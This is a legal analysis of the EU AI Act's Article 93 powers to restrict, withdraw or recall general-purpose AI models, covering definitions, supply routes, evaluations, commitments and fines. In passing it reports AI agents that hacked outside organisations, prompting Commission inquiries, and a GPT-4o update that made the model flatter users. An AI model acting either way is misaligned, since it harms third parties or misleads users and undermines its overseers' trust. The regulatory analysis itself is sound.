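# Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a general-purpose AI model under the EU AI Act

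## The law, the regulator and the ways a model reaches its users

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions have begun to apply in stages since then. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, the products and services that people use. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. A model's provider is the company or person that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (consolidated text of July 2026, published online by the Commission).

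Only the Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes a hybrid arrangement in which national authorities police AI systems and the Commission handles the models. Within the Commission, this work falls to the AI Office, which the Act defines as a function of the Commission, so in law the two are the same body. The Office is small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 staff in its evaluation unit just before the enforcement powers began.

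### A model and the systems that contain it

OpenAI's GPT-5 is one of Marcelin's examples of a general-purpose model. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, with the code needed to run them. ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI builds by adding a chat window, user accounts, filters and other parts to a model. A software company could build a second system on the same model, such as a tool it sells to hospitals for drafting discharge letters. The tool sends a doctor's notes to OpenAI's servers and receives a draft through an API, an interface that lets customers use a model without holding a copy of it. OpenAI is the provider of the model and of ChatGPT, the software company is a downstream provider, and the hospital is what the Act calls a deployer.

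Recital 97 in the Act's preamble treats models as essential components of AI systems, not as systems themselves. This distinction determines who acts against what. If the discharge letters turn out to be dangerous, a national authority can act against the tool without acting against the model. A measure under Article 93 applies to the model itself. If the Commission asked OpenAI to withdraw the model, ChatGPT, the hospital tool and every other product built on it would lose it, whether or not their makers had done anything wrong. The Act also has a drafting problem, because its definitions in Article 3 cover "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems.

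The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. Nobody can measure these directly, so the European Commission uses a rough test, set out in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The model's training must have taken more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), and the model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission accepts that this test can give the wrong answer. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to qualify, even if its training took ten times the threshold. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on them.

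The Commission's guidelines also affect any withdrawal because they define what counts as the same model. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the long first phase of training on bulk data. It treats anything the provider does to the model after that, before or after release, as part of the same model. On this reading, a provider probably could not avoid a request by fine-tuning the model a little further and releasing it under a new version number.

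An outside developer who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant, which roughly means that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach that level. Most people who adapt a published model are therefore not providers of it, and Article 93 covers only requests to providers.

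### Systemic risk and the duties of providers

The Act puts heavier duties on the most capable models. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through everything built on the models.

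Under Article 51, a model can fall into this class in two ways. It can have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for being general-purpose. Or the Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. What counts as high-impact should rise as models improve, because the Commission does not read "most advanced" as a fixed level.

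A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the computation threshold, or of learning that it will. This deadline can fall before training is finished, because companies book computing power in advance. The provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, but it must prove this. It cannot base the argument on safeguards it has added or plans to add. The Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk, and it treats the safeguards as part of the provider's duty to reduce that risk.

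The duties themselves fit in a few lines:

- Under Article 53, every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give downstream providers the information they need to use the model properly, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used in training.
- Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

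Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative within it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from that requirement and the two documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and a training summary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that providers of models with systemic risk must meet all the obligations, even if their models are open-source.

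### Four ways a model is supplied or used

All of these duties depend on a model being "placed on the market", which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, so a free chatbot counts too. The Commission's guidelines give nine examples of placing on the market, from software libraries to mobile apps. These examples fall into four routes according to who holds a working copy of the weights, which is what matters when restricting or withdrawing a model.

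The simplest route is the provider's own app or API. The weights stay on servers that the provider owns or rents, and users only send requests and receive answers. ChatGPT and the hospital tool above depend on this arrangement. The provider can see who its customers are and can change the model, limit it or switch it off.

A model can also reach customers through a cloud company that resells access to it alongside other companies' models. The customer's contract and technical connection may then be with the cloud company rather than the provider. The Commission lists supply through a cloud service and copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as separate ways of placing a model on the market. In the second case, the customer holds the copied weights, but the provider can identify that customer.

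Anyone can download a model with open weights, run it on their own hardware, alter it and pass it on. Under the guidelines' interpretation, the developer who uploads a model to a public repository is its provider, and the company that hosts the repository is not. Not every model with open weights is free and open-source. A licence that forbids commercial use, or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users, disqualifies the model from the open-source exemptions. For recall, the licence matters much less than the fact that the provider does not know where the copies are.

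The last route is internal use, where a company uses a model only for its own work, such as writing code or helping to train its next model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The guidelines nevertheless treat internal use as placing on the market when it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or when it affects the rights of people in the EU. The European Commission's earlier Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), goes further by interpreting the preamble as exempting certain models in purely internal use, but never a model with systemic risk. How far these statements cover a laboratory's unreleased model is disputed, and the answer determines whether Article 93 applies to it.

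One model often reaches users by several of these routes at once, so a provider that closes its API has not necessarily ended supply. The provider can also change. If a developer supplies its model only outside the EU and clearly excludes distribution and use within it, but another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission would treat the second company as the model's provider. The same can happen when a developer withdraws from the EU and another company brings the model back in.

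### From information to fines

The Commission's formal powers start with requesting documents and answers from a provider (Article 91). It can also evaluate the model and demand access to it (Article 92), request measures (Article 93), and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). According to the timeline in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and the enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

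The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that lawmakers adopted in 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these dates, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. The firm advises providers to confirm which of their models are already subject to enforcement. This can be difficult because the Commission treats everything after a pre-training run as one model, so a 2026 update of a model first released in early 2025 could arguably still be in its transition period.

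The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law that governs how online platforms and search engines deal with illegal content and, for the largest of them, wider risks to society. The Commission enforces it directly against services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. DSA enforcement is the natural comparison for Article 93 because the Commission supervises large technology companies under both laws, using similar information requests, commitments and fines, and because the DSA sets out in detail how urgent orders, enhanced supervision and suspension work.

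As of 5 December 2026, no public report of a request under Article 93 has appeared. On 11 September, in answer to a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A month later, Euronews reported on the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

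The formal steps on record are requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the first went out on 24 August. This is roughly what one would expect four months into the new powers, because the AI Office has said it prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". The public record may be incomplete, since Article 93 does not itself require the Commission to announce a request or the talks that can precede one.

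## What "restrict", "withdraw" and "recall" mean for a model

Article 93 uses the verbs "restrict", "withdraw" and "recall", but the Act does not define the first and defines the other two only for AI systems. In the European Commission's online text of Article 3, recall means any measure aimed at a system's "return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use" once deployers have it. Withdrawal means any measure aimed at preventing a system "in the supply chain being made available on the market". The two differ mostly in timing, since withdrawal stops future supply and recall deals with systems that deployers already have.

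Lawmakers may have deliberately left general-purpose models out of the definitions of "recall" and "withdrawal". At least four other definitions in Article 3, including "provider" and "making available on the market", expressly name these models alongside AI systems. Lawmakers also left the recall and withdrawal definitions unchanged when they amended Article 3 in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which added definitions of small and mid-sized companies and clarified "safety component".

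It seems more likely that the drafters of the chapter on general-purpose models used the established verbs without extending the definitions. The Commission's original 2021 proposal defined recall and withdrawal but had no rules for these models. It defined recall only as return to the provider. During the negotiations, the chapter on models was added, and the definition of recall was expanded to include taking out of service and disabling, presumably because software can't be physically returned.

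### The words in product law

The verbs come from EU law on physical goods. The Market Surveillance Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*) governs how national authorities police goods such as toys and machinery. It defines recall as a measure "aimed at achieving the return of a product" that an end user, either a consumer or a business, already has. The General Product Safety Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/988*) covers consumer goods and has nearly the same definition, with "consumer" in place of "end user". Neither definition of recall mentions disabling. Both regulations define withdrawal much as the AI Act does.

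All three laws define a recall by its aim, so a measure is still a recall if few of the products come back. The European Commission's *Recall process from A to Z* (2021), a guide for companies and authorities, reports that the share of recalled products recovered from consumers was generally low. People either miss the announcement or ignore it. Defining a recall by its aim helps a provider that cannot retrieve every copy of a model. The provider has arguably recalled the model once it has taken the steps that could bring copies back or stop their use.

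Consumer law also sets rules for how a recall works. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, companies must directly notify every affected customer they can identify. The notice must carry the headline "Product safety recall", tell people to stop using the product immediately, and avoid words that play down the risk, such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". Customers normally get a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. Article 93 has no such rules, so the Commission would have to include any equivalent in its request.

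Product law also gives some guidance on "restrict". The same regulation lets the Commission adopt measures "prohibiting, suspending or restricting" the supply of a dangerous product, or set special conditions for marketing it, so a restriction is less than a ban. Restricting a model means limiting its "making available on the market", which the AI Act does define for models. For example, a provider could refuse new customers, admit only vetted security companies, or keep the API open while ending downloads.

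Removing a feature is harder to classify. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an incident-response framework for AI developers, urged companies to build the capacity to remove access to individual features as well as whole models. If a provider switches off a model's ability to run code, it limits what it supplies, which looks like a restriction. It also mitigates a risk, and Article 93 lists mitigation separately, with its own conditions.

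A restriction works only if the provider can tell its customers apart. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, including Fable 5. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

### Two ways to read "recall the model"

Lawyers can fill the gap in Article 3 by analogy, replacing "system" with "model" in its definitions. Or they can give the words their ordinary meaning in product law, where "recall" means getting the product back.

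Other parts of the legislation support the analogy. *Recital 164*, in the Act's preamble, refers to "withdrawing or recalling the model" and gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes. So lawmakers expected some product rules to apply to models with adjustments. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out enforcement procedures, allows urgent orders "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". This is close to the definition of withdrawal, with a model in place of a product. The Commission cannot amend the Act through an implementing regulation, but the wording suggests how it understands the term.

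The definition of recall needs a second substitution, because it covers systems that deployers have received. The hospital with the discharge-letter tool is a deployer, but the software company that built the tool is not, and neither is a hobbyist who runs a downloaded model at home. For recall to make sense for models, "deployers" has to become something like "anyone who has received the model".

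The ordinary meaning of recall, which is return, stays closer to the text because Article 3 defines the term only for AI systems. A provider facing a fine could fairly argue that the Commission should not stretch that definition to penalise it. But returning a model achieves very little, since API customers never had a copy and customers who hold the weights can send the file back and still keep a copy. Recall would then have almost no practical effect, and the EU's Court of Justice tends to reject interpretations that lead to that result. I therefore expect the court to accept disabling a model as a form of recall, though no case has tested the point.

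The choice between the readings matters most for copies that already run on customers' own servers. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found only one binding provision on stopping general-purpose models, Article 93, which he reads as covering market availability only. He argues that the words "taking out of service or disabling the use" extend a recall of an AI system to a product already in operation. If those words do not carry over to models, the Commission has no clear basis for asking a provider to have a customer's running copy switched off. The dispute matters less for a model behind an API, because the Commission can specify the steps it wants, such as refusing requests from EU customers after a certain date.

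### Updates, rollbacks, retirements and deletion orders

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States without taking any of them back. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had investigated whether Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, did enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to a recall, and sent the cars a software update with extra alerts and checks. In April 2024, after further crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. It noted that drivers could reverse part of the update.

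In EU consumer law, the Commission's 2021 guide listed technical repair as an alternative to recall, whereas the 2023 regulation treats repair as one of the remedies within a recall and mentions software updates. The AI Act's definition of recall does not include repair, so a provider that patches a model and leaves it running has not recalled it under the Act, although the patch may well satisfy a request to mitigate the risk.

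OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 is closer to what a provider can do with a model on its own servers. On 25 April, the company finished releasing an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed the faulty version, but GPT-4o stayed on the market throughout.

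Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, this would be a "voluntary measure", a corrective action that no authority has required. Providers may also commit to such action in advance. Signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, undertake to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if they cannot find its systemic risks acceptable. Perez points out that signatories make this judgement themselves. The technical steps can be identical to those required by a measure under Article 93, but the provider decides when to start, how far to go and when to stop.

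Companies also retire models for reasons unrelated to safety, usually because a newer one is better or cheaper to run. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it continued to supply the model through the API. Retirement usually doesn't destroy the model either. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

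A deletion order goes further than any of these. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used such orders when a company built a model from data it should not have had:

- Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had to delete facial-recognition models built with its users' photos (2021).
- WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent (2022).
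- Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had to delete models developed from its facial-recognition images and tell third parties to do the same (2023).

The FTC aims to stop a company from keeping the benefit of unlawfully obtained data, so its orders cover copies that nobody outside the company uses. Article 93 does not mention deletion, and the Commission's recall guide lists destroying a product as a separate corrective action. After a recall, a provider could presumably keep the weights in storage, which would help it study what went wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers to preserve a model's weights and operating records when the government orders a stop.

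### What each measure does on each supply route

The table treats disabling as a form of recall. It covers what happens to the model and its copies, not whether the Commission could justify the request.

| Supply route | Restrict | Withdraw | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app or API | The provider changes settings on its servers to block some customers, uses or features. | The provider stops answering requests from the EU. Its own app stops or switches to another model. | The provider cuts off existing customers and cancels their access keys. No copy comes back, because no customer had one. |
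| Cloud company | The cloud company limits which customers can select the model. Customers with their own copies may get new licence terms. | The cloud company removes the model from its catalogue and delivers no further copies. | The cloud company shuts down running instances. Customers with their own copies switch them off or delete them. |
| Open weights | The provider puts future downloads behind an approval form. Existing copies keep working. | The provider removes its download page. Copies on other sites stay up unless their hosts act. | The provider asks people to delete their copies. Each copy keeps working until its holder acts. |
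| Internal use | The company limits which staff, tools or projects can use the model. | There is no outside supply to stop, unless the company sells a service that depends on the model. | The company shuts down running instances. The weights stay in storage. |

When a provider offers a model through an API, withdrawal and recall have almost the same effect. People who own a toaster can keep using it after shops stop selling it, but an API customer depends on the provider's servers for every answer. If each answer is part of a continuing supply, which is the natural reading of "making available", withdrawal cuts off existing customers too. A provider might argue that it supplied the model once, when the customer signed up, so withdrawal stops only new sign-ups. The Commission can avoid that argument by asking for both measures.

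Shutting down copies of a model that run on cloud services depends on other companies' cooperation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that, for AI systems, authorities can in some circumstances ask online service providers or other third parties to restrict access to an API. For models, Article 93 addresses only the provider. Whether a cloud company must shut down a customer's instance may therefore depend on its contract with the provider, and a provider that gave up control over delivered copies by contract may have few contractual rights to enforce.

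It is technically possible to shut down a model that a company uses internally, but the legal basis for requiring this is less certain. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out an argument that a model counts as placed on the market once a company builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting into service includes a company's own use. If the argument holds, recall is the more useful measure for internal models, since a model can be shut down without a supply chain.

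None of the cells describes undoing what a model has already done. This matters for agents, which send messages, place orders and change records. Perez notes that if a provider stops a model from producing more output, other software may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. The program that runs the agent may also remain in place, and its operator could connect it to a different model.

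### When a changed model is still the same model

Under the Commission's rule, a model remains the same model after its provider changes it. This stops a provider from escaping a recall with a superficial patch, but it also means that a request covering "the model" covers a genuinely repaired version. Article 93 has no procedure for lifting a measure, and Perez found no complete account of when operation may resume in any of the instruments he surveyed. The Commission could avoid the problem by naming the affected versions in its request and stating what a new version must achieve before it can return.

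According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), a substantial modification of a high-risk AI system produces a "new" system, which needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the AI Act's requirements. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives new training data and a new stop procedure as examples of changes that can matter for that assessment. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, a digital change to a product can also count as substantial if it affects safety, creates or increases a hazard, and was not part of the original risk assessment.

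Those tests depend on what the change does, whereas the Commission's test for models depends on who made the change and how much computation it took. A model is legally still the same model after a small update, even if the update makes it dangerous. A new pre-training run produces a new model, even if the danger and the brand name are unchanged, and the Commission would then probably need to make a new request.

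A derivative that an outsider has fine-tuned is harder to deal with. Most outsiders fall below the one-third computation threshold for becoming a provider, so the Commission cannot send them a request. It can send one to the original provider, who may have no control over the derivative. Computation is also a poor guide to danger. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, reports cases in which fine-tuning an open-weights model on a fairly small dataset quickly and materially changed its capabilities. An outsider above the threshold is the provider of a new model, and the Commission would have to approach them separately. Their duties are limited to the modification, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

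Who controls the servers may settle more of these cases than whether a modified version legally counts as the same model. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an API and keep the resulting version on their own servers, so they can switch it off along with the original. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have explicitly extended shutdown to derivatives, but only to those under the developer's control.

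In distillation, a developer trains a new "student" model on the answers of an existing "teacher", so the student can acquire some of the teacher's abilities without containing any of its weights. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) classes such a student as an independent model that may need its own assessment, but treats a compressed copy of the original as a modified derivative. An order like the FTC's, which covers whatever a company built from the data, could be drafted to include students. A recall of "the model" probably does not cover them, even if they have inherited the capability that prompted it. The Commission would have to find each student, identify its provider and make a separate case against it.

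## When the Commission may request a measure, and what follows a refusal

Article 93 has three paragraphs. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the first lets the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", request providers to:

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties on documentation, copyright and training summaries and the duty to appoint an EU representative;
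- (b) implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- (c) restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The other two paragraphs deal with talks before a request and with commitments that a provider may offer.

Point (a) leaves out Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If the provider of such a model guards its weights so badly that outsiders could steal them, it breaches Article 55, but the Commission cannot use point (a) to ask for better security. It could fine the provider, or evaluate the model and then ask for mitigation under point (b). If point (c) needs no evaluation, the Commission could also ask the provider to take the model off the market until its security improves. It would then be easier to request a withdrawal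 than better security, which lawmakers can hardly have intended.

The Commission never has to request a measure. National authorities have less choice about AI systems. In the provisions that Perez collects, an authority "shall" prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall a system if its operator does not correct it in time. *Regulating AI Agents* draws the same contrast for serious incidents, where the Commission may choose whether to intervene against a model with systemic risk.

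Others can prompt the Commission to act. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a guide to the Act, national authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own tasks, and downstream providers may file complaints. The software company behind the hospital tool could therefore file a complaint about the provider of its model. The scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can issue a "qualified alert" by simple majority, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

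### The evaluation as evidence

Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board of member-state representatives. It may do so to check whether a provider complies with the Act, if the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also investigate the systemic risks of a model classified as posing them, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

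The European Commission set out the practical arrangements for evaluations in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. Evaluators can get as much access as the provider's own employees, including to the weights and the servers that run the model. The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the tests. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their ties to AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider may object to a particular expert.

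Neither law defines "serious and substantiated concern". A concern is less than a finding, so the Commission need not prove that harm will occur. "Substantiated" presumably means that the Commission has evidence others could check, such as test results showing that the model gave novices effective help with a pathogen despite its safeguards.

Evaluations also need specialists. The AI Office has few, and outside evaluators are also scarce, as Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If every recall had to wait for a formal evaluation, the Commission could pursue very few at once.

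The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are at an earlier stage. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office sent formal information requests after judging those documents insufficient. If the answers are also insufficient, the Office may evaluate the models.

### Whether a recall needs an evaluation first

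The wording of Article 93 favours treating point (c) as independent. Lawmakers attached the evaluation condition to mitigation measures but not to point (c). They also referred to "providers" and "the model" without qualification, while limiting the paragraph on commitments to providers of models with systemic risk. On this reading, point (c) could reach any general-purpose model, including a modest one whose provider refuses to publish a training summary.

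A further, practical argument is that a formal evaluation would cause delay and might add little if a model has already broken into other companies' computers and the provider's own incident report describes how.

However, it seems backwards that the Commission would need an evaluation and a substantiated concern to request a better filter, but neither to request the whole model's removal from the market. A court could avoid this by treating the three points as successive steps, with removal available only after an evaluation has raised the concern and mitigation has failed or could not work. Point (c) would then not cover ordinary models, because systemic risk is by definition specific to the most capable ones.

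Christoph describes the AI Office's powers as designed to escalate, with withdrawal and recall reserved for "the most extreme case". Cornelißen reports that the Commission's spokesman likewise spoke of recall "in extreme cases and where necessary". But neither makes an evaluation a precondition. Christoph would allow a measure when the Office identifies either serious systemic risk or non-compliance, and the latter could apply to any provider.

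Recital 164, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* prints beside the article, supports the reading that point (c) is independent. It lists "risk mitigation measures in the case of identified systemic risks as well as restricting" the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it. The phrase about identified risks most naturally applies only to mitigation, and "as well as" starts a new item.

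The same recital presents all of these requests as ways to enforce "compliance with the obligations". This suggests a different limit, that the Commission should act only against a provider that has breached a duty. The limit may not matter much for models with systemic risk, because Article 55 requires their providers to mitigate systemic risks, so a serious unaddressed danger will usually be a breach. Recitals also cannot override the articles, though courts use them to interpret unclear ones.

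The Commission can probably request a recall from the provider of any general-purpose model, even without an evaluation, if it can point to a breach. The recall must still be "necessary", however. If a provider had only failed to publish its training summary, a court would ask why the Commission had not first requested the summary under point (a). For a model with systemic risk, the Commission would need evidence roughly as good as an evaluation produces, though it could come from an incident report or the provider's own tests. Whether a recall is proportionate to the danger is a separate and harder question.

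### Structured dialogue and commitments

Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. The Commission can skip this step, and the provider has no right to demand it.

Structured dialogue differs from the "technical compliance dialogues" that the Office already holds. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an entry in its online FAQ, reserves the formal powers for cases where those informal talks are not sufficient. The Commission has five years to fine a provider for a breach. Inviting the provider to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to an overall limit of ten years plus any time spent in court, so the provider gains little by dragging out the talks.

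During the dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to mitigate that risk. For example, it might promise to test its agents only on machines without internet access and to let outside experts inspect the setup. The Commission may reject the offer, or it may adopt a decision that makes the commitments binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action. The provider of a model without systemic risk can promise to write a proper copyright policy, but Article 93 does not let the Commission make that promise binding.

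Christoph compares the mechanism to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by offering remedies, without a formal finding that they broke the law. The provider avoids a fine and keeps its model on the market, and the Commission gets safeguards without having to prove in court how dangerous the model is. Christoph warns that vague promises would defeat the purpose, because other providers would conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

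It is less clear what happens when a provider breaks a binding commitment. Unlike the DSA, the Act does not list this among the conduct that can lead to a fine. The Commission could fine the provider for the original breach of duty, if there was one. It could also request the same safeguards under Article 93 and fine the provider for refusing them.

Under Article 6 of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission may reopen fine proceedings that it has closed, for example if the provider has not respected its commitments, measures have proved ineffective, the closing decision was based on incomplete or misleading information, or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. This only helps if the Commission had opened fine proceedings, and a provider can make commitments before the Commission has requested a measure. If the Commission had responded to those commitments by declaring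 that there were no further grounds for action, it would have to start a new case. A court would probably accept that if the provider had broken its commitments, since the declaration depended on them. The Commission would find it harder to justify a new case if the provider had kept its commitments and only the Commission's view of the risk had changed.

### Why the Act says "request"

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to act on its model but cannot ban the model directly. If the provider does not act, the Commission can fine it. The Act uses "request" in the same way for documents under Article 91 and for access under Article 92, where the Commission can also fine a provider that fails to comply.

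The word "request" can mislead, because a company can be fined for not complying. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its August letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can leave a simple request unanswered without risking a fine, although it must not supply misleading information. Article 101 of the AI Act has no such exception. The Future of Life Institute points out that Article 93, unlike Articles 91 and 92, contains no express duty to comply, but it finds a duty to do so in the general duty to cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3). The lack of an express duty matters little for fines, because the European Commission's *Article 101* lists failure to comply with a requested measure as a separate ground for a fine.

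From refusal to fine, the route is as follows:

1. The Commission sends its request, with reasons and presumably a deadline.
2. The provider refuses or lets the deadline pass, and the Commission may open proceedings for a fine.
3. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing.
4. The Commission decides whether the provider failed to comply "intentionally or negligently". If so, it may set a fine, taking account of the nature, gravity and duration of the failure and of any commitments.
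5. The provider pays or goes to court.

A provider that openly refuses a measure does so intentionally. One that tries to recall an open-weights model but retrieves almost no copies has a better defence, because it can argue that it did everything a careful company could.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for failures to supply information or access, but Article 101 sets the same ceiling for every ground. Article 101 does not settle whether the Commission could fine a provider up to 3% for the original breach and up to another 3% for refusing the measure.

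Article 101 refers to "the fine or periodic penalty payment" in its sentence on fixing the amount, and the Implementing Regulation repeats the phrase in its rules on time limits. Periodic penalty payments grow for each day a company fails to comply. But neither law gives the Commission the power to impose them or sets a rate. EU law requires a clear legal basis for penalties, and the Commission cannot create one through an implementing regulation. The phrase looks like a leftover from a template. The Commission does have this power under the DSA.

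A provider that refuses faces a lump-sum fine rather than a daily charge. If the provider kept refusing after the first decision, the Commission could presumably fine it again because that would be new conduct, but each fine would need its own proceedings. The model stays available in the meantime unless the Commission issues an urgent order.

The Commission may also be able to act against a provider's own products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the AI Office supervises AI systems that come from the same provider as the underlying model. If OpenAI refused to withdraw a model, the Office might be able to act against ChatGPT under the rules on AI systems, which allow it to be prohibited. The Office would have to show that ChatGPT itself met the conditions for a prohibition, and the hospital tool would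 still use the model.

### Comparing the fine with lost revenue

An AI company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion last year could be fined at most 3% of that, or €600 million. If it now earns €3 billion a year from EU customers of one model, withdrawing that model from the EU would cost it €250 million in revenue a month. The lost revenue would exceed the maximum fine after 2.4 months.

Revenue overstates the loss, because the company no longer pays to serve those customers. If it normally keeps 40% of the revenue after those costs, it loses €100 million a month, and the break-even point moves to six months. A company that can repair the model in four weeks would have a strong financial reason to comply. One that expects to stay out of the EU for two years would lose €2.4 billion by complying, four times the maximum fine.

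The size of the company cancels out of this calculation. If *s* is the model's EU revenue as a share of the company's worldwide turnover, the number of months until lost revenue equals the maximum fine is:

12 × 0.03 / *s* = 0.36 / *s*

In the example, *s* is 0.15. The fine is larger relative to the model's EU sales for a conglomerate, because those sales may be a small part of its business. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. If a model's EU sales made up 1% of Alphabet's turnover (an assumed figure), the fine would equal three years of those sales. For small providers, the €15 million alternative raises the maximum fine. For a start-up with €100 million in turnover and the same 15% share, that maximum would equal a full year of EU revenue.

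Fast growth weakens the fine further, because the ceiling is based on the preceding year's turnover. If a company's turnover has since doubled, 3% of last year's figure is 1.5% of this year's.

These figures assume the maximum fine, and the fine for a first refusal might be much lower. A provider would also have to consider a second fine, customers who do not want to depend on a model the Commission considers dangerous, and its own liability if the predicted harm occurs. But it may doubt that the Commission will fine it at all. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law. Before enforcement began, civil-society groups and researchers urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence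 and resolve".

### The provider's defences

A provider should normally be able to object before the Commission requests a measure, because Article 94 gives model providers the rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. Under Article 18, an authority must give the provider at least 10 working days to be heard before it adopts a measure, unless the matter is too urgent. In that case, it hears the provider afterwards and promptly reviews the measure. The authority must also state the exact grounds for the measure and tell the provider what remedies it has and the deadlines for using them.

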